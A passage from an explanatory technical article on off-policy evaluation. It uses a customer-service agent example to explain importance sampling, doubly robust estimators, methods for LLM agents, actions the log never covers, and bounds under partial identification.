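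This works only if "calm" and "annoyed" capture everything in the past that matters for the future, a condition called the Markov property. A calm customer who has just answered a detailed question may expect more than a refund, which would make 0.95 wrong for her. The regression also has to be flexible enough to fit the targets in every round. Its errors accumulate because each round uses the previous round's predictions as data. An overestimate of 0.01 at every step adds up to 0.5 over 50 steps. The risk is greatest where the target policy prefers an action that is rare in the log. The estimate of that action's Q is then mostly a guess, and later rounds carry it back to every situation that leads there.

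Jiang and Li, in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the one-step doubly robust correction to sequences. Starting from the last step of each run, the analyst computes

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · ( rₜ + V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ),

where Q̂ is the fitted prediction and V̂ is its average over the target policy's actions. With Q̂ set to zero this is per-decision importance sampling. As in the one-step case, the estimate is unbiased if the propensities are right and the analyst fitted Q̂ on other data.

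But the correction at step t is still multiplied by the product of all the ratios up to t. In the 80/20 example, if the model's prediction of the final reward is typically off by 0.1, the standard error is about 2.2 even with 10,000 runs. Errors in the propensities also multiply. If each ratio is 5% too high, the product after 50 steps is more than 11 times its correct value. The correction is useful for short runs, or for a target policy close to the old one.

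### Weighting by visits

In 2018 Liu, Li, Tang and Zhou proposed, in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, to weight single steps instead of whole runs. Let d_π(s) be the share of its steps that the target policy would spend in situation s, and d_μ(s) the same share for the logging policy. Each logged step then has the weight

( d_π(s) / d_μ(s) ) · ( π(a | s) / μ(a | s) ).

If the target policy would face an annoyed customer in 30% of its steps and the old policy did in 10%, the visit ratio is 3, and each of those steps is weighted by 3 times the ratio for its action. In the 50-step example, if the choices never change the situation, the visit ratio is always 1, so the mean squared weight stays at 1.36 at every step instead of growing to 4.8 million.

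The log shows d_μ but not d_π. For a process that keeps running, the analyst can estimate the ratio from the balance condition that the target policy must enter each situation as often as it leaves it. This again requires the Markov property and a log that covers every situation the target policy would visit. Errors do not multiply over 50 steps as they do in a product of ratios, but the balance condition ties the ratio for each situation to the ratios for those that lead to it, so an error in one situation affects those downstream.

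Visit ratios help when different paths lead to the same situation. But if a conversational agent's situation is the whole transcript, only one sequence of turns leads to it, so its visit ratio is the product of all the earlier action ratios. To avoid that product, an analyst has to replace the transcript with a shorter summary and defend the assumption that the summary leaves out nothing important.

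### When the actions are free text

A language model writes its reply in *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the probability of the reply is the product of the token probabilities. A reply of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A single reply can therefore have the same problems as a long run, even before the customer answers. Models that sample their tokens give nearly every text some probability, so support may hold in theory, but almost none of the new model's replies will appear word for word in the log.

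Analysts often can't calculate the ratios. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, point out that many users use a model through an interface that does not reveal its probabilities. Logs may also mix several prompts and model versions.

It can even be unclear which action an agent took. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* traces one run on a simulated household task in which the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." although it was already there. That command was not available at that point, so the logging software substituted a permitted command that shared some of its words, which sent the agent to a cabinet. The true propensity of "go to cabinet 1" is the total probability of every text that the software would have converted into it, and nobody can list them all.

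In the same paper's experiments, the ratio for a whole run ranged from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10¹⁵. On a question-answering task scored between 0 and 1, doubly robust estimates ran as high as 6 × 10²⁰. These figures are based on approximate propensities, because the logged models always chose their most likely text and so lacked the randomness that importance sampling needs.

### Matching responses by meaning

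Xiang and colleagues avoid likelihoods by comparing what texts mean. Their method, OTROPE, covers single prompts and responses, where running the new model is cheap but human judgement is expensive. The analyst has n responses from an old model that people have scored, and N responses from the new model that nobody has scored. A cheap automatic judge scores both sets. The estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ · ( g(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ) ),

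where z̃ⱼ is a new prompt and response, zᵢ a labelled one, ĝ the judge's score and g the human score. The formula has the same form as the one-step doubly robust estimator.

The weights come from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one pile of material into the shape of another over the least total distance. The method turns each prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then finds the weights that minimize the total distance needed to move the labelled responses onto the new ones. The weights need only be nonnegative and sum to 1, so the best plan matches each new response to the nearest labelled one. If three quarters of the new responses are nearest to labelled response A and the rest to B, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the judge scored A too low by 0.2 and B too high by 0.1, the correction is 0.15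 − 0.025 = 0.125. The version in the experiments smooths this matching to make the calculation easier.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They estimated the share of comparisons that the target model's responses won against a pool of opponents. For RewardBench 2, the labelled responses came from three open models of the Llama and Qwen families, and the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a mixture of its responses with human ones. For Chatbot Arena, the labelled responses came from Koala-13B, and the targets were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each estimate used 1,400 to 1,600 labels. Five small language models judged each comparison by vote. The table gives the mean absolute error over ten repetitions.

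| Target | True win rate | OTROPE | Equal-weight correction | Doubly robust | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.273 |
| Claude and human mixture | 0.870 | 0.066 | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.029 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.414 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.607 | 0.013 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.272 |

The equal-weight correction, called *prediction-powered inference*, adds the judge's average error on the old responses and assumes that the error is the same on the new ones. The true probability ratios were unavailable, so the baselines that need them used ratios from a classifier and may look worse here than they would with the true ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, was off by 0.153 to 0.228 when judging without any correction.

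The improvement is large on Chatbot Arena and less certain on RewardBench 2, where the error of 0.088 has a standard deviation of 0.083 between repetitions. It also depends on how much the embeddings are compressed. When Xiang and colleagues compressed each embedding to 64 numbers instead of 128, the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0.013 to 0.106, almost the same as the 0.108 of the equal-weight correction. They describe the method as still effective at 64 because it kept the lowest error, but it had lost nearly all of its advantage for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

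The guarantees depend on three conditions. One is that the labelled responses cover the same regions of the embedding space as the new ones. Xiang and colleagues checked this by comparing each new response's distance to the nearest labelled response with its distance to the nearest other new response. The two distances were about equal on Chatbot Arena, but on RewardBench 2 the nearest labelled response was nearly six times as far away as the nearest new one, so coverage there is doubtful. Even when coverage is poor, the weights sum to 1, and a response unlike any labelled one gets its correction from a distant neighbour.

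The estimate also needs enough labelled responses near each new one, and how quickly it improves depends on this. The embeddings have a measured effective dimension of about 24 to 29. At 24 dimensions, halving the part of the error bound that depends on labels takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many labels. The experiments did much better than this worst-case rate, but the theory offers little assurance at realistic sample sizes.

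Xiang and colleagues did not test the remaining condition, that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. It could fail for "We will refund you" and "We will not refund you", which may have similar embeddings even though the judge is right about one and wrong about the other. In simulations where the new responses differed greatly from the labelled ones, OTROPE still had the smallest error, but at the largest shift that error was 6.2, against a true value of about 11.5. The paper leaves multi-turn conversations to future work, so the method does not yet cover an agent whose replies change what happens next.

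### Generating the missing observations

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* proposes a simulator for runs of many steps. This simulator, called a *world model*, is trained on logged runs to predict what the environment will return after an action. The target agent acts in the simulator instead of the real environment.

The simulator works on compressed observations, each a list of 64 numbers. At every step, an adapter converts the current list into a form the target language model can take as input, and the model outputs an action. A *diffusion model* then produces the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it in 50 passes. It generates the whole observation at once, whereas a language model would generate it token by token, and an early mistake could spoil the rest. Two other components predict the reward and whether the run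 has ended. The analyst averages the results of 32 simulated runs, or 64 for one of the targets.

Each new observation depends on three things: what usually follows such a history in the log, which observations fit the action just taken, and which would lead to situations where the target model's next actions are probable. The paper justifies the third with a proof that the method recovers the target policy's true distribution of runs if the simulator has learned the logged runs perfectly. The proof is invalid because it multiplies the probability of each logged run by the target policy's action probabilities without dividing by the logging policy's action probabilities.

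For example, if both policies make a single choice with 80/20 probabilities, the correct answer is 80/20, but 0.8 × 0.8 against 0.2 × 0.2 gives 94/6. With the division, the expected future adjustment is always 1 and the influence disappears, as it should, because a web page does not depend on what its reader will do next. The paper presents omitting the division as a way to keep the simulation close to the logged data. In its tests, the influence did improve the ranking of policies, so it may be useful in practice, but it is not exact.

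The experiments used four text environments: HotpotQA (looking up answers to questions), ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (an imitation shopping site). The researchers trained each simulator on 256 to 744 logged runs. These runs averaged 6 to 30 steps, and only 3.5% to 12.5% succeeded. The targets were published models that had produced none of the logged runs. To get policies of different quality, the researchers replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each target's actions with random permitted ones. They also ran every policy in the real environments, then compared the true and estimated rankings of the policies using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

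| Environment | Rank correlation | True score, no random actions | Estimate | True score, all actions random | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, earlier model | 0.67 | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, later model | 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

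The correlation averaged 0.82 across six comparisons, the sixth of which pooled two HotpotQA models. The baselines averaged 0.48 for self-normalised importance sampling, 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation, −0.07 for the direct method, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for plain importance sampling.

These correlations are weak evidence that the simulator can compare real agents. Five of the six comparisons rank only five policies, which differ in how randomly they act, so the rule "more random is worse" would do well without any data. The paper's original version of fitted Q evaluation scored about 0.9 in every comparison, higher than the simulator's 0.82, because its estimate falls automatically as the share of random actions rises. The researchers rightly corrected for this, and its average fell to 0.10. Even the corrected version is not a strong competitor, because it assumes that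 the agent takes the action with the highest Q rather than the one the target model would choose.

The results also vary with chance. The 95% interval for the earlier ALFWorld model runs from −0.91 to 1.00. For the later model, the correlation in single repetitions ranged from −0.50 to 1.00. The 0.80 in the table is the correlation calculated after averaging the estimates.

The estimated scores themselves are far too high. A policy that acted entirely at random never succeeded in 72 real ALFWorld episodes, but the simulator estimated its score at 0.778. This may be partly because the researchers showed the simulator each successful run five times in training to make up for how few there were. These estimates could not be used to decide whether an agent is good enough to deploy. The paper says that rank correlation does not measure whether the estimates are at the right level, and suggests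 using the simulator to choose candidates for a small live test.

The researchers found no consistent relation between a simulator's prediction errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its value estimates, so the owner would get little warning of a bad simulator. Reducing the compressed observation from 64 numbers to 32 completely reversed the WebShop ranking.

The tests did not include targets from a different model family or targets fully outside the log's support. For WebShop and the later ALFWorld model, the logged runs included other versions from the target's own training series. The researchers compiled the simulator's list of actions from the log and capped it at 256. For HotpotQA the list has only "search", "look up", "finish" and "unknown", so the simulator receives no information about what the agent searched for. A customer-service simulator built this way from the ticket log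 would have no entry for closing an account.

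## Actions with no logged examples: the error and the ways to extrapolate

Suppose the owner of the service agent wants it to start closing accounts. The new policy would send a standard reply on 40% of tickets, offer a refund on 40% and close the customer's account on 20%. The log is again the one with a single decision per ticket, where the old agent chose a reply with probability 0.8 and a refund with probability 0.2, and never closed an account. The estimators described so far still return a value for the new policy, and each value implies a success rate for closures, even if the analyst didn't mean to choose one.

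### The missing reward

Under this target policy, replies have weight 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and refunds have weight 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The 400 resolved replies contribute 200 and the 180 resolved refunds contribute 360, so IPS gives 560 / 1,000 = 0.56. If closing an account resolves a share q of tickets, the true value is 0.56 + 0.2q, ignoring sampling error, so the estimate is too low by 0.2q.

Sachdeva and colleagues state this for any log. Let U(x) be the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in situation x, and let δ(x, a) be the average reward of action a in that situation. Then

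bias of IPS = − E[ Σ_{a ∈ U(x)} π(a | x) · δ(x, a) ].

IPS leaves out exactly the reward that the target policy would earn from unsupported actions. Clipping the weights does not help, because clipping reduces variance and the problem is bias. Douglas and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the log holds only actions that the target policy would never take, so the estimate is zero whatever the policy's true value.

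IPS can be less accurate when the old agent rarely took an action than when it never did. Suppose the old agent had closed the account on one ticket in 10,000, and that closing resolves half of all tickets. IPS would then be unbiased, but each logged closure would have a weight of 2,000, and closures alone would add a standard error of about 0.45 to an estimate from 1,000 tickets. If the old agent had never closed an account, the bias would be only 0.1. Douglas and colleagues find that dropping an action from the logging policy can lower the mean squared error.

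*Support divergence* measures how much of the target policy lies outside the log:

D(π | μ) = E[ Σ_{a ∈ U(x)} π(a | x) ].

The support divergence is the share of decisions on which the target policy would take an unsupported action, here 0.2. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight and the support divergence add up to 1, so an analyst can estimate the divergence from the recorded propensities alone. In the ticket log, the average weight is (800 × 0.5 + 200 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.8. Its standard error is about 0.02, so chance does not explain why it is 0.2 below 1, although wrong propensities could. The check estimates how often the target policy would take unsupported actions, but not whether those actions would work.

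Self-normalising hides the weight missing from the logs. Dividing by the total weight gives 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.70, which is right only if closures resolve 70% of tickets. That is the average success rate of the new policy's other actions, half of which are replies at 0.5 and half refunds at 0.9. An owner might well doubt that closures, which lock customers out, resolve tickets as often as this mix of replies and refunds.

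### Where zero sits on the reward scale

Now suppose the analyst scores a resolved ticket as 0 and an unresolved one as −1. Every policy's true value falls by exactly 1, so comparisons between policies should not change. But the IPS estimate does not fall by exactly 1. The 400 failed replies contribute −200 and the 20 failed refunds contribute −40, which gives −0.24, or 0.76 on the old scale. IPS adds nothing for the missing closures, which now amounts to counting every closure as a success, whereas on the old scale it amounted to counting every closure as a failure. The self-normalised estimate becomes −0.24 / 0.8 = −0.30, which is still 0.70 on the old scale.

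The consequences are worse when a program searches for the policy with the highest estimate. A policy that closes every account matches no record in the log, so its IPS estimate is 0, the best possible score on the new scale. A policy that refunds every ticket scores −0.1, so the program would select the one that closes every account, even if the log were longer.

Sachdeva and colleagues calculate that if rewards run from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 0, the policy with the highest IPS estimate can be worse than the best policy by as much as the largest support divergence among the candidates, even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0 and a good policy is worth −0.1. A bad policy is worth −0.7 and takes unsupported actions 60% of the time. If those actions all earn −1, IPS leaves out −0.6 of the bad policy's reward. It then scores the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the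 good one, so one such candidate is enough to mislead the search for the best policy.

### The doubly robust estimator without its correction

The log contains no closures, so the doubly robust estimator can't correct its reward model's predictions for them. London and Joachims (2020) derive the resulting bias in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms* ("arm" means an action). If the propensities are right, the bias equals the model's average error under the target policy, counting only errors on the new actions. The direct method's bias also includes the model's errors on the old actions.

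The smoothed model predicts 0.5 for a reply and 0.7 for a refund. If it predicts the overall success rate, 0.58, for a closure, the doubly robust estimate is 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.58, or about 0.68, and the direct method gives about 0.60. If closures actually resolve 10% of tickets, the true value is 0.58. The direct method is closer only because its underestimate for refunds happens to offset its overestimate for closures. The doubly robust estimator can therefore have more bias than the direct method, even though London and Joachims's upper limit on the bias is never higher for the doubly robust estimator.

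They treat predicting the rewards of new actions as *domain adaptation*, in which a model trained on one population has to work on another. Their upper bound on the model's error is the sum of its error on the log and several other terms. One term measures how much more models of the chosen type could disagree with each other on the new policy's actions than on the logged ones. An analyst can estimate this term without seeing any rewards for the new actions, and can reduce it by reweighting the training records. Another term depends on how well a single model of that type could fit the true rewards of both the old and the new actions. An analyst can't calculate it from the log, because it involves the rewards of closures, which the log doesn't contain.

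### Banning, limiting or filling in

One remedy is to ban unsupported actions and scale up the probabilities of the rest. The ticket policy then sends a reply half the time and a refund half the time, and the log gives an unbiased estimate of its value, 0.70. The self-normalised estimate for the policy with closures is also 0.70, so an analyst who reports that figure has in effect evaluated a policy that never closes an account. A ban requires no assumption about closures, but it rules them out even if they are the best response to, say, a fraudulent claim. It can also take a lot of computation, because the system has to work out which actions the old policy would have supported in every new situation, and after several rounds of learning it has to consult every earlier policy as well.

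Another remedy is to limit how often the policy takes actions with no logged examples. The owner sets a ceiling κ on this rate, called the support divergence, and the learning program considers only policies below it. With κ = 0.05, the new agent could close at most one account in twenty, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the missing reward could be at most 0.05. The program can enforce the ceiling by monitoring the average weight. Sachdeva and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a constant to every reward before weighting, so choosing κ also sets the zero point of the reward scale.

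The analyst can also fill in a reward for the missing action. The bias is then the average error in the filled-in rewards, weighted by the target policy's probability of taking that action. The table shows how different filled-in rewards change the estimate.

| Assumption about closures | Success rate | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| They earn the lowest possible reward | 0 | 0.56 |
| They do as well as the average logged ticket | 0.58 | 0.68 |
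| They do as well as the new policy's other actions | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| They do as well as the rarest logged action | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| They earn the highest possible reward | 1 | 0.76 |

An analyst who doesn't want to pick a row can report the whole range from 0.56 to 0.76. The lowest reward is often a sensible guess, since operators tend to avoid actions they expect to go badly. Sachdeva and colleagues also tried the rule in the fourth row, which they call MinSup, to choose the constant when the owner has no ceiling in mind. It uses the actions that the logging policy took least often as stand-ins for those it never took. The rule's weakness is that a rare action can be unlike the missing one, as it is on the tickets, where the stand-in is a refund.

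Sachdeva and colleagues compared these remedies on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and on records of credit-card fraud. In the photograph test, the action was choosing a category. Because the right answers were known, they could measure each learned policy's actual performance. They removed support by setting every logging probability below 0.01 to zero.

Plain IPS got worse as support shrank, and did much worse when the researchers shifted the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Banning unsupported actions also did poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. Limiting exposure and the doubly robust estimator both did well on both datasets. But when the researchers weakened the reward model by hiding some of its input features, the doubly robust estimator did substantially worse, while the exposure limit, which uses no reward model, was unaffected.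 In the photograph test, with 81% of actions unsupported, choosing the constant by MinSup gave a policy with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for the best available constant and 83.5% when assuming the lowest reward. The researchers recommend the exposure limit in practice.

These tests are easier than the ticket problem, because a category with no support for one photograph will usually have support for others, so a program can learn when that category is right. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) separates *deficient* actions, which the logging policy never takes in some situations, from *new* actions, which it never takes in any. Closing an account is a new action. The analyst must either try it on customers, as *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta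 and colleagues, 2021) proposes for unsupported actions, or find something in the log that resembles it.

### Learning from similar actions

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that reward models can make large extrapolation errors when there are too many actions for the log to cover. But actions often have recorded features, such as a film's director or a drug's ingredients, and the log may contain many examples of each feature.

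The simplest way to use features is to group the actions. Suppose the analyst groups replies with closures because neither gives the customer money. The new policy would give no money on 60% of tickets, and the old one gave none on 80%, so a logged reply gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Refunds keep their weight of 2, and the estimate is (400 × 0.75 + 180 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.66. This is right if the features capture everything about an action that affects the reward, which they don't if customers mind losing their accounts. Saito and Joachims applied weighting by features to large sets of actions in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022).

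*Off-Policy Evaluation with Deficient Support Using Side Information* (Felicioni, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2022) allows degrees of similarity between actions. Its *similarity estimator* assumes that each action's average reward is a weighted sum of the average rewards of supported actions, with weights that add up to 1. If an analyst treats a closure as three quarters like a reply and one quarter like a refund, its assumed success rate is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.60. The estimator splits the target policy's probability of a closure between replies and refunds in those proportions, then applies ordinary importance weights.

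They also adapted the *pseudoinverse estimator*, which other researchers had designed for choosing several items at once. It assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the reward. Suppose the service agent had sent some of its standard replies in a supervisor's name, chosen at random, and these resolved 55% of tickets instead of 50%. Nobody has tried a refund in a supervisor's name, but under this assumption its success rate is

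0.90 + 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.95.

The estimator gives positive weights to the logged refunds and the supervisor's replies, and negative weights to ordinary replies. The weighted sum is wrong if the features interact. For example, the customers who respond to a supervisor may be the same ones who respond to money, in which case the supervisor's name adds nothing to a refund. The method also works only if the log contains each feature of the new action. "Account closed" has never appeared in the log, so the method can't estimate its effect.

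Felicioni and colleagues tested both estimators on data from a large fashion site with 80 possible items. The site had run two policies, one that chose items uniformly at random and one that learned from results. They estimated the learned policy's value from samples of 100,000 random-policy records, after deleting between 10% and 90% of the actions in each situation, and compared the estimates with the learned policy's recorded performance. The table gives the average squared error in the worst 30% of 200 repetitions, relative to the best method in each row.

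| Actions deleted | Self-normalised IPS | Direct method | Pseudoinverse | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.22 | 3.60 | 1.00 | 2.96 |
| 50% | 2.78 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 60% | 3.43 | 1.32 | 2.04 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 5.17 | 1.60 | 8.30 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 6.72 | 1.73 | 7.29 | 1.00 |

The pseudoinverse estimator performs best until half the actions have been deleted from the log. It then becomes unstable, perhaps because some features have disappeared along with the actions. The similarity estimator degrades less. But the researchers deleted actions at random, so the missing actions resembled the remaining ones on average. A real logging policy leaves actions out for a reason, often because somebody expected them to do badly. Extrapolating from the log would then overstate the missing actions' rewards.

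Kishimoto and colleagues relax the assumption that features never interact. Their example is choosing a film's thumbnail, which has a pair of characters, a title position and a title size. An analyst can let some of these features interact if the log contains every combination of them. The remaining features still have to add fixed amounts. The more interactions the analyst allows, the more combinations the old policy must have tried, and if all the features may interact, the method needs full support again.

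They combined this estimator with the doubly robust one in a learning program called PONA. They tested it on KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app in which nearly every one of 1,411 users has a recorded reaction to every one of 3,327 videos, so they could hide some actions and still know how users had reacted to them. Programs based on IPS or on the doubly robust estimator never chose a hidden action. PONA chose some, and chose them better than a reward model that used the same features, which did no better than chance. PONA's overall reward was about the same as the doubly robust program's, so it gave new videos a chance without noticeably increasing total viewing.

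A setting in PONA controls how much it relies on the feature assumption. Kishimoto and colleagues suggest tuning this setting on held-out logs with IPS, the doubly robust estimator or a similar method. Doing so would reintroduce the original problem, because IPS counts every new action as earning zero and the doubly robust estimator depends on an unchecked prediction.

### Learning from other situations

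If the old agent refunded double charges but never late deliveries, the outcomes of those refunds may help predict what a refund would do for a late delivery. *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* proposes grouping similar situations and sharing information within each group. Records might also come from another country or hospital where people did try the action. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* develops this approach for new actions and for rules without randomness. The approach depends on the two populations responding alike, and logs from several comparable places are rare.

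*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses each person's earlier situation to evaluate actions that were never logged in their current one. Suppose all customers were calm yesterday, but half are angry today. The old agent refunded 40% of the calm customers and none of the angry ones, so a refund for an angry customer has no support given today's mood. If we condition only on yesterday's mood, every customer had a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 probability of a refund. For a policy that refunds everybody, each logged refund then has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5.

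DOLCE uses these weights to correct a reward model, as the doubly robust estimator does. Suppose the model predicts that refunds resolve tickets at a rate of 0.8 for calm customers and 0.6 for angry ones, with an average of 0.7. The logged refunds, which all went to calm customers, had a resolution rate of 0.9. The model's prediction was therefore 0.1 too low on these records, which make up a fifth of the log. With a weight of 5, the correction is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1, which raises the estimate to 0.8. In effect, this raises the prediction for angry customers from 0.6 to 0.7, although none of them got a refund.

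This is justified if the model's error is the same for calm and angry customers who had the same mood yesterday and received the same action. Tamano calls this condition *residual invariance*. It is weaker than requiring a correct model, because the model can be wrong about refunds in general as long as it gets the difference between calm and angry customers right. But the log contains refunds only for calm customers. If a refund would resolve just 30% of tickets from angry customers, the true value would be 0.60 and the log would look the same. Tamano's training procedure is designed to make the model satisfy residual invariance, but it can check only the combinations that occur in the log. DOLCE also requires the old agent to have taken the action at some point after each earlier situation, so it cannot evaluate closures.

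In Tamano's simulations, the error of IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator rose sharply as support worsened, while DOLCE's stayed near zero except in the most extreme cases. The simulated data suited DOLCE because they kept support at the earlier time and, by default, had no interaction between earlier and current situations. A test on intensive-care records was less informative. The action was giving a drug that raises blood pressure, and the reward was 1 if blood pressure was adequate an hour later. All four estimators gave 0.953 or 0.954, and the target policy's true value is unknown. The effective sample size for IPS was also 85% of the records, so the logs had few of the gaps in support that DOLCE is meant to handle.

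### Learning from people near a threshold

When a fixed rule chooses actions without randomness, the log contains only one action for each situation. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), the usual estimators for ranked lists fail drastically on such logs because they rely on randomness. Narita and colleagues instead use people who fall just above or below the rule's threshold.

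Their application is a coupon campaign at Mercari, aimed at customers who had signed up four days earlier and had not yet bought anything. The coupon gave customers points worth about $8 if they made a purchase. A model predicted how much the coupon would raise each customer's purchases, and Mercari's rule recommended a coupon for the 80% with the highest predictions. Customers just above the cut-off are much like those just below it, but only those above it get the coupon.

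The method has three steps:

1. For each customer, the analyst averages the rule's decisions over a small neighbourhood of similar feature values. Narita and colleagues call the result the *approximate propensity score*. Far from the threshold it is 0 or 1, and near the threshold it lies in between.
2. Among customers whose score is strictly between 0 and 1, a regression estimates the effect β of the coupon on spending, with an adjustment for the score.
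3. The analyst uses β to calculate the value of a new policy:

V(π) = V(old rule) + β · (share of customers who get coupons under π − share under the old rule).

The comparison near the threshold requires average spending to change smoothly with the customer's features, so that no other jump occurs at the threshold. The last step needs a much stronger assumption, that the coupon has the same average effect on every kind of customer. Without it, β applies only to customers near the threshold, which is still useful to a company that wants to move its threshold slightly.

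Narita and colleagues first ran simulations with 50,000 records and a constant effect, as the method assumes. When 1% of people received random actions and a fixed rule chose actions for the rest, adding the people near thresholds lowered the typical error only slightly, from 0.118 to between 0.112 and 0.115. With no randomness, the error was about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a regression that the researchers had deliberately given the wrong shape.

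The Mercari data covered 89,486 customers, of whom between 2,758 and 9,602 were near the threshold, depending on the size of the neighbourhood. The rule tended to recommend coupons for customers who were unlikely to buy, so a simple comparison made the coupon look harmful. Customers with a coupon recommendation spent less than the others by 17% of average spending. Near the threshold, the estimated effect was an increase of 35% to 92% of average spending over 18 days.

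Mercari keeps 10% of each sale, so an extra dollar of points pays for itself if it brings in more than $10 of purchases. The five estimates of those purchases ranged from $80 to $134, and Narita and colleagues conclude that a wider campaign would be profitable. But the estimates are imprecise. The smallest neighbourhood gave an estimate of $80 with a standard error of $130, and ordinary 95% intervals exclude the $10 break-even point for only two of the five estimates. The most precise estimate comes from the largest neighbourhood, which includes the customers least like those at the threshold.

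These results give some support for lowering the threshold slightly. They give less support for sending coupons to everyone, because Mercari's model predicted that the remaining customers would respond least. Narita and colleagues report no live trial of a wider campaign. The method also can't estimate the effect of a more generous coupon, because nobody on either side of the threshold received one.

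## Bounds when the data cannot settle the answer

An analyst who doesn't want to guess how often closures work can report every value that fits both the log and a few weaker assumptions. Economists call this *partial identification*.

### Worst-case bounds

In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander split the value of a target policy into a part that the log identifies and a part that it does not identify. The first part comes from actions that the logging policy sometimes takes in the situation at hand, and the second comes from actions that it never takes there.

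For the policy that closes the account on 20% of tickets, the identified part is the IPS estimate of 0.56. Closures can add between 0 and 0.2, so the range is 0.56 to 0.76.

Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, introduced bounds of this kind for the average outcome of a treatment. For refunds, with rewards between 0 and 1, they are

P(refund) · E[Y | refund] ≤ E[Y(refund)] ≤ P(refund) · E[Y | refund] + P(no refund).

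The width of the range for an action is the share of tickets that got a different action. The bounds need no assumption about how the agent chose, so they hold even if a supervisor gave the refunds to friendly customers. In the ticket log, the value of refunding everybody lies between 0.18 and 0.98, and the value of sending everybody a standard reply lies between 0.40 and 0.60. An analyst can replace the refund range with 0.9 only because of the random draw.

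The range for the policy with closures includes 0.58, the logged success rate, so we can't tell whether the change would be an improvement. The new policy is better if closures resolve more than 10% of tickets, because 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58. With 1,000 tickets, sampling error adds about 0.04 at each end of the range, and a longer log would reduce only this error.

*The Certification Exponent* (2026) studies when logged data are enough to prove that a new policy beats the one that produced them. The log contains no rewards for untried actions, so a proof must allow for those rewards all being zero. As a result, a policy that really is better can remain unproven however much data is logged. If closures resolved half of all tickets, the new policy would be worth 0.66, but its lower bound would still be 0.56.

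### When an outcome can be very bad

Worst-case bounds depend on the worst possible outcome. Suppose that closing the wrong account can lose a major client, which scores −50 on a scale where a resolved ticket scores 1. The lower bound falls to 0.56 − 0.2 × 50 = −9.44, while the upper bound stays at 0.76. If losses had no limit, there would be no lower bound. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that an analyst can then learn nothing about the average outcome from the data without adding assumptions.

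An upper limit on the probability of the severe loss makes the range useful again. If at most a share p of closures leads to that loss and the rest earn at least 0, the lower bound is 0.56 − 10p, which is 0.46 for p = 1% and 0.55 for p = 0.1%. We can't get this limit from the log. To be 95% confident from direct evidence that p is below 0.1%, we would need to observe about 3,000 closures without a severe loss.

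### Assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes

Suppose the old agent refunded customers whose parcels were up to six days late, and no others. Refunds for parcels six days late resolved 70% of tickets, and we want to know what percentage they would resolve at eight days. If the success rate changes by at most 10 percentage points per day of lateness, it can change by at most 20 points over those two days, so it lies between 50% and 90%. Manski's bounds would allow anything from 0% to 100%.

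Mathematicians call a function with such a limit L on its slope *L-Lipschitz*. Khan and colleagues apply the limit to the average outcome in each situation, since individual outcomes can differ sharply between two similar customers. They first fit a reward model r̂ to the situations with support. For a situation x without support, the bounds are

lower(x) = the largest value of r̂(xⱼ) − L · d(x, xⱼ),

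upper(x) = the smallest value of r̂(xⱼ) + L · d(x, xⱼ),

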